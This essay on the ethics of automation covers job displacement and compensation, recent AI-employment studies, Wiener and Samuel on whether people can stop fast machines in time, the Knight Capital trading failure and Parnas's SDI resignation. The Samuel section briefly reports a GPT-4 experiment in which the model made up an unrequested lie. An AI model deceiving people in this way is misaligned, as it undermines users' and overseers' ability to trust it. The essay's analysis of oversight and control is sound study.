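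Suppose a firm installs automatic machinery and gains 10 million dollars after paying for it. Its former workers find worse jobs or none, and lose 6 million. A change passes the usual cost-benefit test, which derives from work by Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks in 1939, if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. The table compares four versions of the case, in millions of dollars.

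| What happens | Firm's other owners | Workers | Neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody compensates the workers | +10 | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| The firm compensates them in full | +4 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| The workers already own 60 per cent of the machinery | +4 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Nobody compensates them, and the plant does 5 million of damage to a river | +10 | −6 | −5 | −1 |

The first three versions pass the test and the last fails. The test does not distinguish the first from the second, because the total is the same whether or not anyone compensates the workers. In the third version, the workers' share of the gain exactly covers their loss, which is roughly what Wiener hoped union ownership would achieve.

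The moral complaint about the first version is that the workers bear a loss they did not agree to so that others can gain. Adding up dollars also hides that 6 million may matter more to a few hundred households than 10 million does to the shareholders. And when a project passes the test, the winners by definition can afford to compensate the losers, so it is harder to excuse them if they don't. Lord Byron made this complaint in 1812 on behalf of the framework knitters, after a new frame had let one man do the work of seven. In a letter that Noble reprints, he wrote that "we must not allow mankind to be sacrificed to improvements in mechanism".

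But an uncompensated loss that someone did not choose is not always a wrong. A baker who loses customers to a better baker suffers such a loss, and few people would say that her rival has wronged her. Losing a job to a machine seems worse when many people lose their jobs at once and have nowhere else to go, as would have happened with Wiener's factory without employees.

K. William Kapp, an economist who had emigrated from Germany, rejected the narrow accounting in *The Social Costs of Private Enterprise*, published in the same year as Wiener's book. He counted as social costs all the losses that private production imposes on third parties or the public, including air and water pollution, unemployment and the losses workers suffer from technical change. He called capitalism "an economy of unpaid costs". Kapp's definition helps identify who bears the losses, but it is less useful for deciding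 whether a change is worth making, because the workers' 6 million may be part of somebody else's 10 million, whereas the damage to a river is not a transfer to anyone.

Even so, the two kinds of loss are harder to separate than they seem. When a plant closes, the public pays the unemployment benefits and the town loses tax revenue. The economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi argue in *Inefficient Automation* that displaced workers need time to move into new occupations, and that many cannot borrow to support themselves in the meantime. Firms do not take into account that automation cuts these workers' incomes when they can least afford it. In their model, this makes automation faster than is efficient, and a government would want to slow it down even if it cared nothing about redistribution.

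### The case for the machines

Time's *AUTOMATION* reports that Benjamin Fairless of US Steel defended automation in the 1950s by calculating that a 1955 car would have cost more than $65,000 if the car industry had stopped improving its tools in 1908. A new Ford actually cost around $2,000. His point does not depend on the figure being right. Detroit had jobs because machinery had made cars cheap enough for ordinary people to buy.

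David Ricardo had made a grimmer argument during the machine-breaking of the 1810s. In Noble's summary, Ricardo sympathised with the workers but thought resistance would hurt them more in the end. They might lose some of their jobs if they accepted machinery, but they might lose all of them to more advanced competitors if they refused it. Noble replies that a modern company often installs the machinery and then moves abroad anyway. That does happen, but his reply is at least as much about trade and companies' ability to move as about machines.

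Brown and Leaver, the two Canadians in *Fortune*, were as enthusiastic as Fairless. They called the human machine tender "at best a makeshift" and praised machines for never asking for higher wages. But they admitted that the automatic factory might cause waves of temporary unemployment, and they wanted retraining, higher pay and a working week of two or three days, partly because factories that can produce in huge quantities need customers with money. In a story Reuther liked to tell, a Ford official showing him round an automated engine plant asked how he would collect union dues from the machines, and Reuther asked how Ford would get them to buy cars.

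If the gains are large and the losses are real, someone should compensate the people who lose, but it does not follow that engineers should. An engineer cannot tell in advance who will lose a job and has no power to tax those who gain. A government can do both, at least roughly, and it can make every firm contribute, so that no firm loses business by doing so. This argument seems right about compensation, but like Bridgman's case for leaving the uses of science to society, it works only if society knows what is coming, and engineers often know years before legislators or unions do. Wiener's letter is best understood as an attempt to meet a smaller obligation than compensation, which is to give warning. He told the people likely to be harmed what the machine was and how soon it might arrive, and he offered his help.

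*Time* reported that Wiener also warned a society of managers, at a dinner in New York, that automatic factories might come into use too quickly.

### What happened to jobs

The ten to twenty years Wiener gave ended between 1959 and 1969. US unemployment averaged 5.9 per cent in 1949, 5.5 per cent in 1959 and 3.5 per cent in 1969, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Korean War, which began ten months after his letter, did not cause mass unemployment either, and the rate in 1952 was 3.0 per cent. His forecast was more accurate about the technology. General Motors put an industrial robot to work in 1961 and began using programmable controllers at the end of the decade. But these machines spread slowly, and the economy created new jobs faster than the machines removed old ones.

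Automation hurt some workers in ways the unemployment rate does not show. Noble describes strikes at oil refineries where supervisors kept the plants running without the union's members, because automatic controls did most of the work. The companies then used the strikes as an opportunity to automate further. After one strike the union had to accept the loss of 433 jobs, and in 1964 the *Oil and Gas Journal* wrote that automation had disarmed the union. The refinery workers who kept their jobs had lost much of their bargaining power, which comes close to Wiener's point about mechanical slaves.

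In *Progress without People*, Noble also blamed automation for unemployment, noting that Canada's average rate had risen in every decade of the computer age, from 2.7 per cent in the 1940s to 9.3 per cent in the 1980s and about 11 per cent in the early 1990s. By 2019 the rate had fallen below 6 per cent, although computers had spread much further, so they can hardly have been the main cause of the earlier rise. In an exchange about *Forces of Production* in the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner and Fallows also objected to the book's bleak view of what automation does to workers. Kuttner, who ran a machine-tool software business, thought that programmable machine tools could make a small workshop more flexible.

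AI has revived the forecast, since programs now do some of the office work that used to require a graduate. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Even in the most exposed group, employment had grown by about 4 per cent since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, compared with 6 per cent overall.

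Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 per cent lower a year earlier. The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with their own work.

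Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they adjust for each occupation's education requirements, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll data. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and when they adjust for remote work, which others suspect is the real cause. The Harvard economist David Deming is not convinced that AI is to blame, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026).

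In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no effect on unemployment. They used the government's monthly household survey to follow graduates aged 22 to 25 through June, July and August 2026, when a new class enters the job market. Unemployment in this group was 7.3 per cent, according to Reporter.gr, citing the *Washington Post*. The averages for earlier summers since 2022 ranged from 6.3 to 7.8 per cent, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect on hiring*. Compared with older graduates and with young people without degrees, young graduates did no worse than in previous years. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking, or had not started, added almost two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

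Both findings could be correct. Someone who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop is missing from the payroll count of young programmers, but the household survey records her as employed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, fits this explanation fairly well. It reports that initial earnings fell by 13 per cent among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. It also reports that their initial employment fell by 5 percentage points, which is harder to reconcile with a normal summer. But that figure covers only the most exposed graduates, and an average for all graduates could easily fail to show their difficulties.

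Managers' expectations are consistent with this. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners. In an experiment within the survey, some managers read about a need for extra staff to do standardised tasks, and others about a need for staff to do tasks that required judgement. Those who read about judgement tasks were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. The survey measured intentions, and the managers may turn out to be wrong about their own firms.

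So far, the evidence does not support Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment, but it gives some support to his worry about routine work. If AI is the cause, the loss falls mostly on people who are not hired, rather than on workers who are dismissed. These people have no union and may never learn which job they would have got. Beginners have traditionally learned their trade on simple tasks, and Rost and Stephany ask how firms will develop experienced workers if AI does those tasks. This may also be an externality, because each firm saves money by not training anyone, but all of them may later be short of experts.

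### If full automation is coming anyway

Some developers now argue that none of this is up to them. Mechanize, an American company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI systems, made this case in a 2025 essay, *The future of AI is already written*. The company's founders point out that inventors have often made the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that a technology arrives once its prerequisites exist, whoever is working on it. They expect AI that can fully replace workers to beat AI that only assists them, because firms that hold back will lose to firms that don't. In their view, the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

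Mechanize's history of invention is largely sound, and Fortune's automatic factory of 1946 is a good example. But the argument built on it, like other no-difference arguments, shows at most that somebody will build such machines, not who will own them or whether anyone will compensate the people they replace. It also leaves the timing open, and if Mechanize can hasten full automation, developers can affect the timing too. A delay of a few years could let a 55-year-old worker reach retirement, or give a government time to set up a retraining scheme.

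## Wiener and Samuel on machines that act faster than people, 1960

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener lectured in Chicago to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the journal *Science* published a version on 6 May 1960. His letters of the 1940s had been about who would use automatic machines and who would pay for them. In the lecture he asked whether the people in charge of such a machine could stop it in time.

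Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people cannot always change a machine's course in time, even when the machine is not especially clever. He attributed to the man in the street the belief that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it, from which people often concluded that a machine always remains under its makers' command. But over a limited range of tasks, machines are much faster and more precise than people. We may eventually understand any machine we build, but possibly not until long after it has finished its task. Human criticism may then be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". Wiener compared this to a driver who sees a wall and hits it before he can stop the car.

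### The checkers program

Wiener's main example was a program for playing checkers (draughts), which Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion, describes how such a program gives each legal move a score and plays the move with the highest one. A perfect player would consider every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, but checkers has far too many for this. The score might combine the number of squares the player commands, the freedom of the pieces to move, and the number of pieces, each multiplied by a weight.

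A program that never changes its weights is easy to beat, because a trick that works once will always work. A learning program reviews past games and adjusts the weights so that positions typical of won games score higher. Wiener mentioned 10, 3 and 2 as one possible set of weights for command, mobility and pieces, and 9, 4 and 4 as another. The table applies them to two invented moves.

| | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Score with weights 10, 3, 2 | Score with weights 9, 4, 4 |
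|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 31 |
| Move B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 29 | 34 |

The program plays A before the adjustment and B after it, although nobody has told it to prefer B.

According to Wiener, programs of this kind could clearly beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. They were still clumsy in the endgame because they used the same strategy throughout, whereas a player with few pieces left on the board needs to manoeuvre into position rather than attack directly. He concluded that such programs escaped from the "completely effective control" of their maker.

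This conclusion goes too far. A pocket calculator does long division better than its designer, but he can still switch it off. Samuel could have ended any game the same way. Wiener later acknowledged that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could beat the program again after more instruction and practice. The defeats show that Samuel did not foresee his program's moves. That is harmless in checkers, but it would be dangerous in a machine that could do serious damage before anyone reacted.

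Wiener thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day decide when to launch nuclear missiles. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, since enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice the country's survival. People were also losing the time to overrule it. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, notes that a president who had sent bombers had two or three hours to recall them. With missiles, he had a few minutes to decide and could not recall them.

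### Power without information

Human oversight of a fast machine requires information as well as the power to switch it off. Wiener illustrated this by comparing two medical conditions. A paralysed patient cannot move his muscles. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have perfectly good muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he gets no signals from his body about its position or whether he is about to fall. Someone in charge of a fast machine may be in the second patient's position, because he has a working switch but does not find out until too late that he should have used it.

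Wiener's next example was a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum productivity. It makes so many bottles that he goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory takes months to ruin him, and he fails to stop it only because he learns of the unsold bottles too late. A weekly count of the warehouse or a better goal, such as profit, would have saved him.

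Wiener took the general lesson from stories about magic, in which wishes come true too literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener wrote that if we use a machine with which we cannot "efficiently interfere" once it has started, we had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a work on AI in education, omits "efficiently" when it quotes this sentence. The word matters because people can often interfere with a machine and still fail to prevent the harm.

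Taken literally, Wiener's demand that creators be quite sure of a machine's goal is too strict. Nobody can be quite sure that a goal written in advance covers every situation, and Wiener's own stories suggest that people are bad at stating what they want. But the demand applies only to machines that people cannot usefully interrupt. A creator who is unsure of the goal can still make the machine slower, make its actions reversible, or make sure that somebody gets information early enough to act on it.

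### The timing condition

Wiener did not give a formula, but his argument implies one. A person can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm can no longer be averted.

Suppose that a wall comes into view 65 metres ahead of a car, and that the brakes can reduce its speed by 8 metres per second every second. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the car needs *v*²/16 metres to stop, so the driver must have his foot on the brake within

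(65 − *v*²/16) / *v* seconds.

Suppose also that he needs 0.5 seconds to notice the wall, 0.4 to understand what it is, 0.3 to decide to brake and 0.3 to move his foot, which adds up to 1.5 seconds. These figures are invented.

| Speed | Braking distance | Time until braking must start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 km/h | 25 m | 2.0 s | The car stops 10 m short of the wall |
| 90 km/h | 39 m | 1.0 s | The car hits the wall at 49 km/h |
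| 108 km/h | 56 m | 0.3 s | The car hits the wall at 87 km/h |

Driving 50 per cent faster reduces the time available to react by about 85 per cent. At 108 km/h, even a driver who reacted twice as quickly would crash. But if he could see the wall from 105 metres away, he would have 1.6 seconds to react and could stop with his ordinary reactions. Earlier information can therefore help more than faster reflexes, and the same is true for pilots and for drivers who supervise a car that steers itself.

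The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a person who acts in time may still do the wrong thing.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its automatic router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how the router failed. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

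Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. The code included a counter that stopped the router from sending more orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked his work. The new software reused a marker that had once switched Power Peg on.

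On the morning of 1 August, orders carrying this marker reached the eighth server and set off the old code. Without its counter, the code kept sending new orders for customers whose orders were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete but did not pass this information on to the router.

While handling 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. The trades also moved prices, by more than 10 per cent in 37 stocks. Other investors had no say in this, but some paid more or received less than they otherwise would have, while others got better prices.

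Knight had a chance to prevent the loss before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, its system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that referred to the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit, and it became slow and inaccurate when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the cause while the router continued to trade. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This is a natural response to trouble after an update, but it activated the old code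 on those servers too and made the problem worse.

Knight's staff could disconnect the router, but they lacked the information to use that power well. They did not need to understand the fault to stop the losses, so a standing instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have spared them the delay of diagnosing it. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

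### Automatic limits

If people are too slow to stop a machine, another machine may be able to do it. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. On average, the unwanted position grew by about $2.5 million a second, and Knight lost about 7 per cent of the position's value. The table uses these averages to estimate what a limit that blocked orders might have saved.

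| What stops the router | Time | Size of position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic limit of $2 million | Under 1 second | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| An automatic limit of $100 million | 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
| A person, after five minutes | 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| What actually happened | About 45 minutes | $6,650 million | $460 million |

The estimates are crude, because the router may not have traded at a steady pace and a smaller position would have been easier to sell. Still, a loose automatic limit would probably have done far better than an alert person.

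A tight limit will sometimes halt legitimate trading, and a limit on the wrong quantity does nothing. Knight had a control that stopped the router from trading at prices more than 9.5 per cent away from the market price, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, such as the 212 that caused the trouble. Designers also tend to guard against the last accident. In October 2011 a Knight trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote live prices, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

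With an automatic limit, people still make the decision, but they make it earlier, when they have time to think. Whoever sets the limit is responsible for it. This should usually be more than one person, because the engineers know how fast the router can trade and the managers know how much the firm can afford to lose. Choosing to have no limit is also a decision. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, so it can hardly have thought them impractical.

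American law tries to hold someone responsible for these choices. Under a 2010 rule, brokers must have controls that block orders above preset limits, and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" for complying, and he did not notice the mistake. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar error, and all of them believed that the firm complied. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The order was against the firm, not the chief executive. Requiring a signature makes it easier to find someone responsible, but it doesn't protect anyone if the person signing cannot tell whether the statement is true.

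*Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note on the case by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes Andrew Ceresney, then co-director of enforcement at the SEC, as saying that the pace of trading is a reason to hold brokers to high standards. Wiener would have agreed, since a machine's creators owe more care beforehand when people can do less once it is running.

### The scientist in a slow process

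Wiener thought that similar problems arise when a person acts faster than the process he is part of. Science is so slow that fifty years are like a day in a person's life. A scientist sees only a small part of the process and may die before the main effects of his work appear. Feedback lets a gunner correct his aim within seconds, but it reaches the scientist too late or not at all.

The scientist therefore has to use foresight in place of some of the missing feedback. Wiener wrote that even a scientist who believes his work serves good ends must keep re-examining that belief, although he can do so only in part. This re-examination requires an "imaginative forward glance at history", which Wiener admitted was difficult. He accepted the scientist's creed that incomplete knowledge is better than none, but denied that it justifies using every new power as fast as possible.

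Percy Bridgman's complaint that physicists would make bad forecasters also applies here, and Wiener's own prediction of mass unemployment partly supports it. But scientists can imagine where their work might lead and keep revising their forecasts, even if many turn out to be wrong. Poor foresight is also a reason to introduce a new machine gradually, so that people can learn from its effects while they can still change the machine.

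### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He had created the checkers program and knew better than Wiener how it worked. He also worked for IBM, which wanted the public to feel comfortable with computers, though that does not show he was wrong. Before the program was first demonstrated, IBM's president predicted that the demonstration would raise the company's share price by 15 points, and it did, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel*. A 1960 newspaper headline, reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new*, reported that IBM experts saw no threat from electronic brains.

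Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives a long extract from the reply. Samuel's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine has no will, and it cannot do anything until somebody has instructed it how to proceed.
2. Apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in.
3. Its apparent intentions are therefore the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.
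4. Anyone who denies this must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

The idea of subsidiary intentions is a good answer to the claim that a learning machine has purposes of its own. Samuel wanted his program to win, and he wrote the rule for adjusting its weights. When the program began to select a new kind of move, it was still applying his method to reach his goal.

Step 2 is less secure because it is ambiguous. It is true of the checkers program if it means that the program and the data it receives together determine what the machine does, but false if it means that the programmer foresaw or intended what the machine does. Wiener made this point in *God and Golem, Inc.* He granted that the designer had in a sense built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence, but argued that if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, he should have had no difficulty in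 beating it. A learning program also picks up part of its style from its opponents, so some of what it does comes from them and not from the programmer.

Step 4 offers too few choices. Someone can believe that the machine has no will, that people do, and that a programmer may still fail to predict or stop what he has started, which is all Wiener's argument about time requires.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) defends a position close to Samuel's. It discusses an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, made up a lie that nobody had explicitly asked for. The paper compares this to an automated car factory that runs by itself once somebody has pressed the start button. On this view, the machines never decide to adapt but only execute a program that made them adaptable from the beginning, and responsibility for the product belongs to the person who started the process.

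Somebody has to start the machine, but that person may not be the one who should answer for the result. At Knight, the customers' orders set off the faulty code, and nobody would blame the customers. Knight arguably started the machine itself when it connected the router to the market that morning, but it is to blame because it had left old code in place, failed to check an installation and set no working limit. Its responsibility comes from what it knew or should have known and what it could have done.

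### Who answers for a learning machine

Samuel does not discuss blame in the extract, but if a machine's intentions are always its programmer's, as he holds, a programmer cannot excuse himself by saying that the machine decided. This view makes programmers responsible, but in one respect it goes too far. The programmer whose X-ray device crushed a patient did not intend to crush anyone, even as a subsidiary intention. We can blame him for negligence without claiming that he intended the result.

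Wiener thought creators could predict that they would lose control of their machines, so the comparison with the drunk driver applies. A creator who cannot follow what a machine is doing has less control over it and may be less to blame for a particular action, but a creator who expects this has a greater duty to get things right before starting the machine. Wiener's view seems more lenient, and leads towards a responsibility gap, if the reduced blame is considered without this duty.

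Samuel was right that a learning machine is not a rival with a will and that responsibility stays with people, but Wiener was right that people may still not understand the machine in time. Knight's router is a useful test because it did not learn. It followed its instructions exactly, as Samuel said machines do, and still lost hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone worked out why.

A machine that learns is harder to predict. Programmers often use learning because they cannot write down the rule they want. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, quotes Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of MIT on how people recognise patterns without knowing how they do it. A programmer who lets a machine find such a rule for itself has not specified its behaviour in advance in the way Samuel suggests. But he has still chosen what counts as success, what the machine learns from, and how much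 it may do before somebody checks it, and those are the choices he can fairly be held to account for.

Samuel never came to share Wiener's fears. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Almost two decades later, in comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. By then computers had done much good and had not started a war. But Wiener had described what might happen if people used fast machines carelessly, and twenty years without a catastrophe cannot refute that. Samuel also accused those who followed Wiener of "flaying the computer for man's failings". This is unfair to Wiener, who, like Samuel, blamed people. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener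 called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

### The gadget worshiper

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener used the term "gadget worshiper" for a kind of engineer, or manager of engineers, who admires machines because they are free from human limits of speed and accuracy. Wiener suspected that the gadget worshiper also has a less respectable motive, which is to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous decision. He may place that responsibility on chance, on superiors whose policies he cannot question, or on a machine that he does not fully understand but takes to be objective.

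Most of Wiener's examples were much older than computers. Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom to eat first. A firing squad has blank cartridges among the live ones, so that each man can believe he did not kill the prisoner. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, argued in his defence that he had followed his superiors' orders. Wiener expected the official who pushes the button in a nuclear war to ease his conscience in the same way.

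He admitted that this motive was hard to establish in any particular case. People also have good reasons to hand decisions over. A lottery can be the fairest way to share out a scarce medicine, and a broker who installs an automatic limit is taking responsibility for a danger he cannot handle himself. The difference is whether the person is prepared to answer for choosing the machine and for the instructions he gave it. Samuel's principle is useful here, despite his quarrel with Wiener, because a machine without a will cannot take the blame.

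The gadget worshiper also likes machines because, as Wiener wrote, such a servant will not reprove its master "even to the extent of a questioning glance". A human subordinate who hesitates over an order warns the person in charge while there is still time to withdraw it.

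## David Parnas's resignation from the missile defence panel, 1985

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that newspapers nicknamed Star Wars. It explored a defence in which satellites and ground stations would detect and shoot down Soviet missiles bound for the United States. Much of this would have to happen faster than people could direct it, so the plan depended on software.

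In May 1985 the Pentagon office in charge of SDI invited David Parnas, a software engineer, to join a panel on the computing problems. The work paid $1,000 a day, according to Parnas's *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (1988; first published 1987). Parnas had helped to develop the battle computer program for the Navy's A-7 fighter-bomber, and he told The New York Times (1985) that he had no objection to weapons development in general. He recalled in *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* (1987) that he had heard SDI was a way out of the arms race. He attended the panel's first meeting but resigned on 28 June, sending eight short essays with his letter. He was the first scientist hired by the SDI office who was known to have quit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*.

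### What the software had to do

The panel carried on without him and reported in December as the Eastport Study Group. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) divides the flight of a long-range missile into three phases.

| Phase | Time available | What there is to hit |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | Several minutes | One large, fragile missile, whose engine makes it easy to detect |
| Midcourse | 20 to 30 minutes | About ten warheads from each missile, possibly mixed with decoys |
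| Terminal | As little as 40 seconds | The warheads, once the atmosphere has separated them from lighter decoys |

The best time to hit a missile is during its boost phase, before it releases its warheads. But few of the orbiting weapons would be close enough. A weapon with a range of 2,000 kilometres covers about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface, so if the Soviet Union launched all its missiles from one place, only about 2.5 per cent of the orbiting weapons could fire during the boost phase. The figure rises to about 10 per cent if the launch sites are spread over an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres.

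The software would have to recognise the attack, work out each missile's path, tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to weapons, and check which targets had been destroyed. Under the timing condition implied by Wiener's argument, a person might approve the start of the battle but could not approve each shot. *Star Wars: What Is the Professional Responsibility of Computer Scientists?* quotes an article in *Science* that put the program at up to 100 million lines of error-free code.

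### Why Parnas thought nobody could trust it

Most engineering relies on continuous functions, in which a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. A steel beam that safely carries ten tonnes will bend only slightly more under ten and a half, so an engineer who tests it at a few loads can infer how it behaves at the loads in between. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained that engineers cannot safely make the same inference about software. Changing one digit can make a program follow a completely different path, and there are far too many paths to test. A program with only 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, and checking a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

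Programmers cope with this by trial and error. They test a program, release it with some mistakes still in it, and correct those as users find them. Parnas thought this process was why so much software is reliable enough to use, and that SDI would make the process impossible.

Software that aims weapons relies on assumptions about the enemy's missiles to recognise them, decide how often to measure their positions and filter out noise. Wiener's predictor had a mild version of this problem, because weights calculated from one flight predicted another less accurately than a cruder method did. The Soviet Union would have had good reason to build missiles and decoys that violated the American assumptions. It could also attack the satellites and the links between them, so the programmers would not know which parts of their own system would still work.

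No one could test the system realistically, either. The military tested aircraft software extensively after even a minor change, first on the ground and then in flights that came close to battle conditions, and errors still appeared in combat. There was no comparable way to rehearse a Soviet nuclear attack.

The battle would also be over before anyone could repair the program. Parnas described programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships to modify software, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. He thought military software became reliable only through corrections like these.

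Parnas did not expect mathematical proof to replace testing. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and they showed only that a program met its specification, which could itself be wrong. John McCarthy (1985), a pioneer of artificial intelligence at Stanford, objected in *Computing for SDI* that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. McCarthy was right, but a program proved correct against a mistaken description of Soviet decoys could still have failed to stop the missiles. In a letter that July, McCarthy (1985) also accused the critics of speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against SDI. This was unfair to Parnas, who had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft and was still a consultant to the Navy.

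In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), Parnas argued that if the United States could not trust the shield, it could not give up deterrence, which meant threatening to retaliate with its own nuclear weapons. The shield would therefore not make those weapons obsolete. He did not need to prove that the software would fail, and his argument leaves open that it might have worked the first time, as some complicated machines do.

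### A decentralised defence

The Eastport Study Group accepted much of Parnas's argument. It agreed that the software would contain errors and that nobody could test the whole system except in a war. It also criticised contractors for choosing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as something to add later. But it concluded that suitable software could be developed within several years if the system's design did not rely on tight central control.

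In a centralised design, every weapon would share a complete picture of the battle. The panel preferred small groups of satellites that would act largely on their own information. Some would waste shots on the same target, but the panel estimated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20 per cent. The looser design would also have simpler software, and the failure of one part would do less damage.

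Engineers could also test a few groups and infer how the whole system would perform. The panel compared this to testing offensive missiles. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 per cent of such missiles to hit in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's.

A decentralised design was a good answer to the problem of complexity, but a weaker one to the problem of unknown targets. Copies of the same program have the same mistakes, and a decoy that fools one group of satellites will probably fool the others. A popular argument for SDI had a similar weakness. It held that three layers of defence, each stopping 90 per cent of the warheads that reached it, would together stop 99.9 per cent. If the layers fail independently, 10 warheads out of 10,000 get through. But suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a single flaw disables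 all three layers. The average number that get through is then

0.05 × 10,000 + 0.95 × 10 = 509.5,

which is about fifty times as many. These figures are invented, but testing the layers separately would not reveal the difference. The panel also considered it beyond its expertise to say how far designers should allow for attacks on the defence itself. Much of Parnas's case depended on such attacks.

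Parnas and the panel were also judging SDI by different goals. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but hoped that by the first decade of the 2000s a defence could leave Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. Even an unreliable system might do that. Parnas was judging SDI by Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete. He could be right that the software would never achieve this even if the panel was right that it would complicate an attack.

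The United States never built the shield. Since 2004 it has had a small number of ground-based interceptors intended for the much easier task of stopping a limited attack, such as one from North Korea.

### The duty to refuse and to speak

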